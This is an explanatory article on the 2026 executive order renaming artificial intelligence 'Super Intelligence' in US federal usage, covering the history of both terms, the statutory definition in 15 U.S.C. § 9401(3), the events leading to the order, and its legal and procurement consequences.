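# SI.gov and the Trump administration's renaming of artificial intelligence as "super intelligence"

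## What "AI" and "superintelligence" meant before the renaming

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in the official language of the US executive branch (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In October the White House moved its AI policy website from AI.gov to SI.gov. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), said the new name would give the technology a fresh image and calm worries about jobs and safety.

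Before the renaming, "superintelligence" already meant something else. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that the technology industry usually writes it as one word and uses it to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The federal term is two capitalised words and covers everything that one federal statute classes as artificial intelligence.

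### Where the name "artificial intelligence" came from

The phrase "artificial intelligence" entered the language through a 1955 grant application. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on thinking machines. His co-signers were Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) planned a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Its list of problems included the use of language, "neuron nets" (the precursors of today's neural networks), and machines that improve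 themselves.

Before the renaming, the term "artificial intelligence" set no standard of performance that a program had to meet. A program that played checkers badly counted as AI just as much as one that might someday outthink its makers. The word "artificial" doesn't imply a judgement of quality either. It means that people made the thing, as with an artificial lake, which is still a real lake.

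McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for effect. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume, published as *Automata Studies*, for which Shannon wanted a modest title. McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian. He recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that for the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before, though nobody had found an earlier use. He was recalling all of this some thirty years later, and warned that he had not consulted any documents.

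By McCarthy's account, the foundation paid half of the $15,000 requested for the 1956 meeting, most of the guests came for short stays, and there was no real joint work. He thought the meeting's lasting contribution was naming the field. "Artificial intelligence," too, was a bold label that some of the best people in the field at first declined to use. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who with their colleague Shaw had brought one of the few working programs to the meeting, kept using the term "complex information processing" for some years.

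### The definition in federal law

Congress defined AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The act was one division of the annual defense authorization law, which Trump had vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI and Congress enacted over his veto. The definition, at 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3) in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter (2022), has one sentence on what an AI system can do and another on how it does it.

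The table applies each element of the definition to an ordinary spam filter and a frontier chatbot, two programs at opposite ends of the field. A frontier chatbot is a conversational program built on one of the most capable language models of its day.

| Element of the definition | Spam filter | Frontier chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A "machine-based system" | Software on a mail server | A large language model running in a data center |
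| "Human-defined objectives" | Keep junk out of the inbox | Carry out the user's request within the developer's rules |
| "Predictions, recommendations or decisions" | An estimate that a message is junk, and a decision to divert it | Answers, advice, computer code, commands to other programs |
| Influence on "real or virtual environments" | A different set of messages in the inbox | An altered file, or a person who acts on the advice |
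| Inputs, from machines and people, with which to "perceive" an environment | Incoming mail, and users' clicks on "report junk" | Prompts, documents, images, web pages |
| Automated analysis that turns those perceptions into models | Word statistics from past mail | Training on a very large body of text |
| "Model inference" that yields options for information or action | A score for each new message, then inbox or junk folder | Possible next words, one after another, until a reply is complete |

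The spam filter meets every part of the legal definition, even though it may use only simple arithmetic. A simple filter counts how often each word appears in junk and in wanted mail. Suppose "lottery" appears in 2% of junk messages and 0.02% of wanted ones. The ratio is 100, so when the word appears, the filter multiplies the odds that the message is junk by 100. It does the same with the ratios for the other words and diverts the message if the final odds exceed some limit. Nobody would think such a program clever, but in law it is artificial intelligence just as much as a system that writes software or proves theorems, because the definition contains no measure of how well a system performs or how many things it can do.

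The definition is less clear about whether systems that do not learn from data count as AI. In the same section, Congress defined machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence" in which systems learn from data without explicit programming, which implies that some AI does not learn. Yet the second sentence of the AI definition describes systems that build models by automated analysis, and a filter made only of hand-written rules ("divert anything with this subject line") builds no such model. The filter may well count as AI if that sentence only describes what AI systems typically do, but not if it sets a requirement. Modern systems learn from data and qualify on both readings.

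The Technology Policy Institute's *We Need a New Definition of AI* calls the definition's broad wording appropriate for an act meant to coordinate the use of AI among government departments and promote its development. A broad definition does little harm when the law mostly sets up committees and supports research. Congress also limited the definition's scope by opening the section with the words "In this chapter", so it applies to other laws only where their drafters adopt it.

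Drafters of legal definitions of AI often borrow from earlier ones. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) sorts the definitions in existing and proposed law into four lineages, including one from US defense legislation and one from the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies. The first sentence of § 9401(3) follows the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word. American officials and their foreign counterparts have therefore meant roughly the same thing by "AI", even when they disagreed on other matters.

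### Superintelligence as a level of ability

The classic account of a machine far more intelligent than humans is I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", published in 1965, ten years after the Dartmouth proposal. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

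Good also made an argument from his definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be far better at it than any human. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, however, even a better designer might make only slow progress, and Good did not rule this out. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not depend on this forecast.

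The current technical sense of "superintelligence" owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 1998 paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The later wording drops the explicit comparison with the best humans but keeps the large margin and the breadth. The breadth requirement excludes many impressive programs, such as Bostrom's example in the book, Deep Fritz, which was superhuman at chess but could do nothing else.

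Neither of Bostrom's definitions specifies how the intellect works, and the 1998 paper allows for a digital computer, a network of computers, or cultured brain tissue. Artificial intelligence is a kind of technology, defined by what it is made of and how it operates, while superintelligence is a level of ability, defined by outperforming people. The spam filter is AI but nowhere near superintelligent, and cultured brain tissue might be superintelligent but would not be a machine.

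The two words also require different evidence. One can tell whether a chatbot is AI from how it is built, but judging whether it is superintelligent means comparing its work with that of the best people in nearly every field, and arguing about which fields count and how large a margin is "much".

Companies began using the word in the 2020s, at first in something close to Bostrom's sense. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a post on the governance of superintelligence, by which they meant "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's loose term for a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control superintelligent systems. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power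 OpenAI had secured by then, but the team lasted less than a year.

One of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, left and in June 2024 founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders announced that the company's only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. They used the word for a goal the company had not reached, as a reader of Bostrom would expect.

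Meta used the term more loosely. At the end of June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gathered the company's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. The division included the teams behind Meta's existing language models and AI products, so people working on ordinary software now had "superintelligence" in their department's name. A month later Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, though it described superintelligence as "now in sight", which meant it was still a future technology. Microsoft formed its own superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman in November 2025. By the summer of 2026 the word had been used in recruitment and publicity for several years, but these companies used it for what they hoped to build. The federal order also applied it to existing software such as spam filters, which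 gave the term a second meaning.

### Kratsios's office and the reach of an executive order

Congress created OSTP in 1976 as part of the Executive Office of the President. Its director advises the president on science and technology, helps the budget office set priorities for research spending, and coordinates the agencies that do or fund research. The office writes no binding regulations for industry and runs no large programs. Its influence comes from access to the president and the power to bring other departments together. In a typical example from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on AI education, the OSTP director chairs a task force that includes the secretaries of education and labor.

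Kratsios, a politics graduate, came to the post from investment and government rather than a laboratory. He worked for the investor Peter Thiel before joining the first Trump administration, where he became the US chief technology officer in 2019. Between the two Trump terms, he was a managing director at Scale AI, a training-data company that Wang ran at the time. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director in March 2025. He is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the title the law firm Wiley Rein uses for him in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The distinction helps when reading presidential orders, which often assign work to the assistant without mentioning OSTP.

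An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and a president's power to issue one has to come from the Constitution's grant of executive power or from an act of Congress. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it held that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills by order. A president has much clearer authority to instruct agencies about their own letters, reports and websites, because doing so is managing subordinates.

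Only Congress can amend a statute, so a presidential order cannot remove "artificial intelligence" from § 9401(3) or from the names of bodies that the same chapter establishes, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Regulations are a little easier to change, but an agency that adopted a rule after public notice and comment must normally repeat that process to alter it. An order can start the process but cannot replace it. Congress, the courts, state governments and private companies choose their own vocabulary, although agencies can use the conditions of federal contracts and grants to press some companies to adopt particular terms.

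Giella compares the change to SI with Trump's earlier orders on the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense, which also ran into these limits. Federal officials had authority over the names on federal maps and changed the Gulf's to "Gulf of America" in January 2025, but Mexico did not have to follow. A statute sets the Department of Defense's legal name, so the September 2025 order only added "Department of War" as a secondary title for correspondence, ceremonies and other non-statutory settings.

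Orders are also easy to undo. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a long order on the safe development of AI, in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. But agencies had by then spent more than a year acting on it, and their measures had to be found and dealt with one at a time. Another order of January 2025, which the notes to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduce, required the president's science assistant and two other advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

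## How Trump came to rename AI, July 2025 to September 2026

Trump complained about the word "artificial" fourteen months before he replaced it. In July 2025, he launched the AI Action Plan, his administration's AI policy strategy. "I can't stand it," he told the audience. "I don't even like the name." He said the technology was "not artificial, it's genius" and asked whether somebody could straighten the matter out. In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) recalls taking the remark as another improvised riff. Trump had added "I actually mean that", but he offered no replacement except perhaps "genius".

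In December 2025, Trump suggested the name "supreme intelligence" while signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to fight state AI laws. Federal officials kept saying "AI" for another nine months.

### The poll of September 19

By September 2026 the White House was under pressure to act on AI. Heads of AI companies and members of Congress were warning that the technology might advance beyond people's ability to control it, and some wanted worldwide limits, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). Trump refused to slow development through closer government oversight, saying he did not want to hinder the industry and that the United States needed to stay ahead of China.

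On September 14, Trump responded on Truth Social, his social network, to the calls for "guardrails", the rules and technical limits that keep AI systems from doing harm. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. Novak (2026), in *This Was Trump's Big Week to Take Action on AI*, treats the post as a refusal to take the subject seriously. Trump did take a position, that a president's judgement can replace rules, but he didn't say what developers should test before releasing a model or whom they should tell when something went wrong.

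It was also unclear who in the White House would exercise that judgement from day to day. David Sacks, the previous "AI czar", had left after reaching the limit on days that a part-time government adviser may serve. Trump promised to appoint a successor. When people speculated that it would be Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump denied it on Truth Social.

On Saturday, September 19, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to help rename the technology. He called the existing term "inaccurate" and proposed "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", the last being his idea from December. Two of the three had the initials SI, but "Super Intelligence" was not yet among them.

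On Sunday, a day after the list appeared, Trump removed "Supreme Intelligence". The News International's *Trump reveals two final names he’s considering for AI* (2026) reports his explanation that the word made people think of the Supreme Court and that the option was losing badly to the other two. Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) attributes the change to anger among some of his religious supporters, who found the comparison ungodly. Both may be right, since a name that offends many voters will probably also lose.

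That left "Superior" and "Extreme", yet two days later Trump announced "Super". The accounts don't make clear how he arrived at that name. Novak writes that it won "after several polls and revisions", which implies that a later round included it. Hendrix describes it as another option that Trump preferred. *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'* (Jira, 2026) adds that both Trump and the White House polled the public, on X as well as Truth Social. Neither Novak nor Hendrix gives any figures. Even full results would be weak evidence of what Americans wanted, because the voters were people who follow Trump or the White House online and cared enough to take part.

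Trump was still using the old name. On the same weekend as the poll, he announced a new body called the "AI Force", which an "AI Czar" would run. On Monday, September 21, he returned to regulation. He claimed that the United States was leading China and wrote that he was "not going to stifle Growth" in a technology that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet, itself".

### The speech to the UN General Assembly

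Trump made the announcement on Tuesday, September 22, in a 37-minute speech to the UN General Assembly in New York. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that he spent much of it defending the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. He also talked about Ukraine, Venezuela, drug trafficking and UN reform. He turned to AI about half an hour in, after attacking immigration, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

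Trump announced the new name and also defended his AI policy. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" the technology. He granted that every major new technology brings challenges, but compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about the climate. He said those who had once predicted that global warming would kill everybody within 12 years were now saying that "AI is going to kill us all". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he vowed to encourage the technology rather than rein it in.

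Trump's climate comparison relies on the idea that if a group has raised one false alarm, listeners have some reason to discount its next one. This works only if the same group raised both alarms, and Trump offered no evidence that it did. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI that week came from the heads of companies that build it, who clearly do not oppose the technology. The comparison also requires the first alarm to have been false. RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026) notes that scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing climate change, so at most Trump could claim that a sound warning had been exaggerated.

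Trump also said the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, when "it is not fake. It's actually amazing." He announced that from then on "all United States documents and hopefully the world's" would use "super" instead. He said the new term "sounds much better" and called it "much more accurate". He seemed unsure whether others would adopt it. "Let's see if I have any power," he said, and told the assembly that they would all find out soon.

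Taken literally, "all United States documents" would include acts of Congress, which a president cannot rewrite. Officials knew from the speech what Trump wanted, but each office had to guess what to do about existing reports, job titles and quotations from the law. Trump himself still called the technology "artificial intelligence" in the sentence rejecting a "globalist scheme".

Before the week of meetings in New York, leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, fearing that it would develop faster than anyone's ability to control it. Neither the United States nor China joined them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted those two countries to begin talks like the ones the United States and the Soviet Union held at the height of the Cold War, arguing that the governments with the most capable AI bear "the greatest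 responsibilities to humanity". The Associated Press' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) contrasts fears about AI with Trump's name for it in its title.

The European proposal called for binding measures, which would put duties on every country that accepted them and require somebody to check that they complied. Guterres's proposal was closer to the talks between Cold War rivals, who didn't submit to a common authority. Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" fits the European proposal much better than Guterres's, and his own officials were already discussing something like Guterres's proposal with China.

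### How fast officials followed

Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, sent the first written instruction that Tuesday, shortly after the speech. In an email with the subject line "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI", he told the staff of the Bureau of International Organization Affairs to replace every reference to "Artificial Intelligence" in their "documents and positions" and to use "SI" in all remarks and press material.

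Drager's email covered only one bureau, but that bureau runs the American missions to the UN and other multilateral bodies. Its diplomats had an immediate use for the instruction, because the UN Security Council was to discuss AI the next day. ABC News reported that when the Associated Press obtained the email on Wednesday, it was not clear whether other parts of the State Department would make the same change. The whole department did so in October. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extended the change to speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records alone. Drager's email, as quoted, made no such exceptions.

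France, which held the presidency of the Security Council that month, had called the September 23 meeting because it thought the council had paid too little attention to AI as a threat to peace. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman addressed the council. The French had also arranged for Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, and Clement Delangue, a founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to take part remotely.

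Altman told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and described a future in which power is concentrated and people feel that the technology is "something being done to them". Pearl (2026), in *Altman and Amodei Performed Their Stop-Us-From-Murdering-the-World Routine*, is plainly tired of hearing such things from people who keep building the technology, but notes that Altman made specific requests, including fast and accurate reporting of AI incidents with an agreed classification. Governments could set up such a scheme by agreement, much as they exchange warnings about disease outbreaks, without giving any international body the power to stop a company's work.

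Kratsios, speaking for the United States, began by thanking the council for another chance to discuss "the most consequential technological development of our time", which he identified as "superintelligence, formerly known as AI". Cowing (2026), in *Super Intelligence Has Arrived!*, counted nine uses of the new term in the 573-word speech. As Cowing quotes the prepared text, the opening spells "superintelligence" as one word, so on its second day the new name was already being written the same way as the older technical term.

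The renaming did not change the administration's policy on international governance of AI. Trump's "totally rejects" at the General Assembly repeated language that Kratsios had used a year earlier. At a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2025, Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In New Delhi in 2026, several months before the renaming, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and presented this as something the administration had already said many times, according to Common Dreams.

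That policy rules out less than it seems to. "Centralized control" describes an international authority with power over national governments or their companies. It does not obviously cover an agreement between two governments to tell each other about accidents, which is close to part of what Altman was asking for. The main question is whether such agreements would be enough, and the European leaders who wanted binding measures evidently thought not. A voluntary system depends on each country's willingness to report its own failures, and a country that thinks it is in a race has a reason to keep quiet about them.

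By Thursday the new term had reached television. Sebastian Gorka, an adviser to Trump, was a guest of the anchor Ed Henry on Newsmax, a conservative news channel, when Henry used the phrase "AI race" about the rivalry with China. Gorka interrupted him, repeatedly saying no. "Sorry. It's SI," he said. "As of this week, it's Super Intelligence." Trump had told the UN only that he hoped others would follow, but Henry immediately accepted the correction and thanked Gorka for the clarification from the White House.

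At that point the change rested on a speech and on how individual offices had interpreted it. On September 23, Cowing, who runs a NASA watchdog website, asked whether a formal order would follow and when NASA would have to start changing its websites. He also noted that an "AI Czar" in charge of an "AI Force" would now be confusing. Trump signed the executive order six days later.

### Xi Jinping's visit

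Chinese President Xi Jinping landed near Washington on September 23, the day of the Security Council meeting. Before he arrived, the two governments had been discussing a channel for raising concerns about AI with each other. Bessent had said the previous Sunday that there would be a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that might affect national security. If it works, such a mechanism would let a government that sees an AI system behaving dangerously explain what is happening before the other government mistakes an accident for an attack.

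Trump gave a state dinner on Thursday, with Altman and Elon Musk among the guests. Speaking at the White House that day, Xi called China and the United States leading nations in AI and said they should keep its development "always under human control". Neither president gave details of their discussions about AI, and the status of the notification mechanism was unclear at the end of the week.

Novak argues in his title that Trump had a chance to act on AI and "all he did was rename it". That is about right as a description of what the White House announced. It is less secure as an account of everything that happened, because governments often negotiate this sort of channel in private, and Novak himself thinks it very likely that the two presidents talked about AI. On AI safety, the summit's public output was Xi's sentence about human control and, from Trump, the High IQ post and a new name.

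### Trump's reasons and other people's explanations

Trump's main objection, both in July 2025 and at the UN, was that "artificial" means fake, as in "artificial flowers", rather than man-made, as in "artificial lake". Many people may hear the word the same way. His dislike of it looks sincere, since he had voiced it well over a year before anyone could gain much from it.

Trump's other reason, accuracy, came later and is less convincing. "Supreme" means that nothing ranks higher, "superior" means only better than something else, and "extreme" does not even specify in what respect. Someone looking for the accurate word would have had to choose between these claims, but Trump put all three to a vote and then announced a fourth, "super". He was still making the argument in early December 2026, when, Giella reports, he called "super" a much more accurate term, though he conceded that the technology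 "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". That caution is somewhat at odds with his dismissal of the warnings in September.

Trump had separate reasons for opposing regulation, namely growth and the race with China. Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, took the main message of the UN speech to be that the United States would keep racing to lead the world in AI. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains that once an administration treats technological primacy as a matter of national security, it can describe any slowing of American development as a danger in itself. This explains the policy but not the renaming, since the policy would have been the same under the old name.

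Hendrix says the renaming appears to come from Trump's obsession with seeming dominant. He cites the AI Action Plan's stated goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and Trump's later remark, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins." These quotations show that Trump wants the country to dominate in AI, but not that he changed the name for that reason, so Hendrix is right to say only that it "appears" so.

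Novak suggests a more personal motive, that Trump gets a thrill from dictating what other people call things. He points to earlier renamings such as the Gulf of America and, in the summer of 2026, "Lake America" for Lake Ontario. He also calls the whole affair a distraction. The timing gives that some support, since Trump opened the poll five days after the guardrails post, during an argument about AI safety that he wanted to avoid. But Trump had been toying with the announcement since 2025, and his upcoming General Assembly address was an obvious occasion for it. A distraction from AI would also more naturally have been about something else. There is better evidence that Trump enjoys having power over words, because he came close to saying so at the UN when he wondered aloud whether he had enough power to make the name stick.

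## The executive order of September 29, 2026

The White House posted the official text of the renaming order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), shortly after 5 p.m. in Washington on Tuesday, September 29. Earlier that day, Trump had hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Politico called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

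The renaming order, number 14434, gave officials a written rule and a list of documents they could leave alone.

### The stated purpose

In his speeches Trump had objected that "artificial" sounded fake, but in the order he argued instead that American developers had outgrown a name some 70 years old. He wrote that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human ...", in a passage that Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* quotes at length. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports a similar complaint in the White House fact sheet, that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

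The complaint has some historical basis, since McCarthy and his co-signers proposed in 1955 to simulate intelligence. But the passage gives only modest support for the word "super". Trump wrote that the systems "increasingly amplify human ingenuity", which describes them as tools that help people do more. He did not claim in the passage that superintelligence in the older sense exists.

There was little consultation on the name. Stanciuc reports that "super" beat "superior" intelligence in a Truth Social poll, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order cites no other consultation. Stanciuc places the poll after the UN speech. If that is correct, Trump's followers were approving a name he had already announced to the General Assembly.

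### The duty to use the new name

The order's central sentence makes it administration policy that the executive branch "shall use" the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old ones. Every executive department and agency must use them in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. The last category covers almost anything an agency writes for itself, from job titles to slides. On its face, it also covers future regulations, because a regulation isn't a statute.

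Under the same sentence, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the use of the old terms "in any applicable setting". It is unclear what this requires of officials. Read narrowly, the clause only repeats their duty to write "SI". On a broader reading, they must also ignore other people's use of "AI", and could send back a grant application because the applicant used the old term.

The wide reading conflicts with existing law. The Freedom of Information Act entitles people to request records that they reasonably describe, and a request for a particular contract for "artificial intelligence software" meets that standard. An agency that invites comments on a proposed rule must consider the relevant ones, whatever terms they use. Trump himself could not have followed the wide reading, since he had to name the old terms to replace them. None of the provisions listed in *Trump Signs 'Super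 Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) requires an agency to reject anything. The narrow reading is therefore safer, although the phrase "any applicable setting" leaves a zealous office some room to interpret the order more widely.

Both halves of the sentence apply only "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Presidents put this phrase into many of their orders, including ambitious ones, so Stanciuc probably reads too much into it by taking it as an admission that the order may not reach very far. The phrase also requires agencies to use the new name wherever the law allows, not just in the easy cases. Where a statute prescribes specific wording, the statute takes precedence.

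Edwards lists no penalty for using the old name and no deadline for agencies to finish the change. An employee who keeps writing "AI" is disobeying an instruction from the president, and a supervisor can handle that like any other disobedience. The order imposes no duty on anyone outside the executive branch.

### The same systems, and the documents that stay as they were

The order defines Super Intelligence by the existing statutory definition of AI in § 9401(3), so the two terms cover the same systems. An agency required by statute to count its AI systems, for example, has exactly as many to count as before. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* also concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies covered by federal law.

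This definition fits badly with the stated purpose. Trump justified the name by what frontier systems can do, but he applied it to every program the statute covers, including spam filters. Nothing in the definition limits the name to systems capable enough to justify the word "super".

Borrowing the definition has a practical advantage. If Trump had written a new one, officials would have had to decide whether each system was AI, Super Intelligence, both or neither. A term meant for letters and websites could also have affected who gets funding and who has to report what.

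The order leaves all statutes unchanged and exempts regulations, contracts, grants, presidential actions and other documents that the government had already issued. Trump's earlier executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed on June 2 and the Federal Register published on June 5, therefore keeps its title. Anyone citing it has to write "Artificial Intelligence" so that other people can find it.

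The exemption lets agencies leave their old documents unchanged, but they may still revise them by the usual route, which for a contract generally means a formal modification. Many will have no reason to do so. Federal contracts often run for five years once the government has used all its options to extend them, so an agency may well be managing an "AI" contract from 2025 and an "SI" contract from 2027 at the same time, for the same kind of software.

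### A procurement notice, part by part

Suppose a department wants to buy software to sort incoming benefit claims, using money Congress gave it "for the procurement of artificial intelligence", with a reference to § 9401(3). The department writes a new notice inviting companies to bid. The duty applies to this notice because it is neither an earlier document, which would be exempt, nor a statute. But the notice's authority comes from an act that uses the old term.

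| Part of the notice | Wording under the renaming order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Title and summary | "Super Intelligence Tools for Claims Processing" | The department is writing a new public communication |
| Description of the work | "The SI system must flag incomplete claims" | These are the department's own words |
| Name of the act that provides the money | "Artificial intelligence", if the name contains it | Only Congress can change the name |
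| Quotations from the act | "Artificial intelligence", as Congress wrote it | Any other wording would misquote the law |
| Definitions | "'Super Intelligence' means artificial intelligence as defined in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)" | The line ties the new name to the statute |
| Clauses from an existing regulation | "AI", wherever the regulation has it | The regulation stands until the agency amends it |
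| References to earlier contracts and orders | Their original titles | The order exempts earlier documents |

The State Department's cable of October drew its line in much the same place, as DiMolfetta and Heckman describe it.

The definitions line in this notice helps prevent misunderstandings and disputes over the term "Super Intelligence". Without it, a small company that sells a simple document classifier could take the term to mean the most advanced models and not bid. A rival with a frontier model could argue that the department had promised to buy something better than a classifier. Suppliers can challenge an ambiguous notice before the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, but they normally have to do so before bidding closes.

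The purchase has to be artificial intelligence as Congress defined it, whatever the notice calls the software. A department can't use the new name to buy something the act doesn't cover. It also can't refuse a qualifying product because it doesn't seem superintelligent, unless the product fails to meet requirements set in the notice.

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which covers how agencies acquire and use AI, takes its definition of AI from the defense authorization law for 2019, not from § 9401(3). The older definition lists several kinds of system, any one of which is enough, so a program made only of hand-written rules may qualify under one definition but not the other. A department that replaces "AI" with "SI" in a notice under the 2022 act would therefore inadvertently change the definition that applies. To avoid this, it needs to state that "SI" in the notice means artificial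 intelligence as the 2022 act defines it.

### Sixty days to propose a definition

The borrowed definition was temporary, and Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence as legislative language. Counting from September 29, the deadline was November 28, 2026. Kratsios could consult the heads of other agencies as he saw fit.

Press accounts disagree about who was to receive the draft. Free Press Journal reports that it was to go to Congress, while Edwards writes that Kratsios was to draft it for the president. Edwards's version is more likely, because Kratsios also had to recommend further executive actions, which a president would take. A president can keep an adviser's draft private, change it or drop it, but a proposal is harder to withdraw quietly once it has reached Congress. It would still become a bill only if a member of Congress introduced it.

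Kratsios also had to evaluate whether the new definition should expand the existing one or replace it. Expanding § 9401(3) would keep everything now defined as AI within the law and add some other systems, while replacing it could exclude systems that are now covered. For example, if the new definition required performance at the level of the best human experts, it would exclude the spam filter and most of the software that agencies now report as AI, and any legal duty that depended on the definition would stop applying to them. Congress could also replace the words and keep the substance, which would write the current arrangement into law.

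Any of these would need conforming amendments, which are changes to other statutes to keep them consistent with the amended one. If Congress removed the term "artificial intelligence" from § 9401(3), another law that adopts the definition by reference would point to a term that was no longer there. Wiley Rein expects the affected laws to include the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act itself, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the provisions authorizing AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

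The firm also expects any changes to build on the themes of Kratsios's Security Council speech. In that speech, he opposed new international bodies and talked about testing models, coordinating cybersecurity, prosecuting harmful uses and promoting American technology abroad. These themes would help a drafter decide what the law should be for, but not whether a system such as a spam filter should count as Super Intelligence.

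According to Edwards, the borrowed definition holds until a president or Congress changes it. A president could therefore sign another order giving "Super Intelligence" a narrower meaning in federal documents, while every statute kept using "artificial intelligence" in the old sense. The two names would then cover different sets of systems, so officials could no longer use them interchangeably.

### What lawyers expect from two vocabularies

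Lawyers began warning their clients within days. *AI by any other name?*, an analysis that Dykema lawyer Dickey wrote for an association of privacy professionals, points out that companies may soon see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts, internal policies and vendor questionnaires still use "AI". Dickey advises companies to ask how to manage two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in one setting but not in another, rather than whether every "AI" should become "SI".

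If a state requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with "artificial intelligence," the federal government's use of another term does not change that requirement. A business that copied federal usage and put "This service uses SI" on its website could confuse its customers and might break the state's rule. It is safer for the business to keep "AI" in anything it writes to comply with state law and add "SI" only in what it writes for a federal agency.

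The term is harder to handle in vendor questionnaires, the forms on which a buyer asks a supplier about its products and practices. If a form asks, "Does your product use Super Intelligence?", a supplier with an ordinary spam filter would answer no if it had the technical sense of superintelligence in mind, and yes if it knew about the order. Federal law punishes suppliers that knowingly make false claims to get paid by the government. An honest misunderstanding is not a knowing falsehood, but a company would rather not have to prove that it misunderstood. The form needs to include the definition, and if it doesn't, a careful supplier will include it in the answer.

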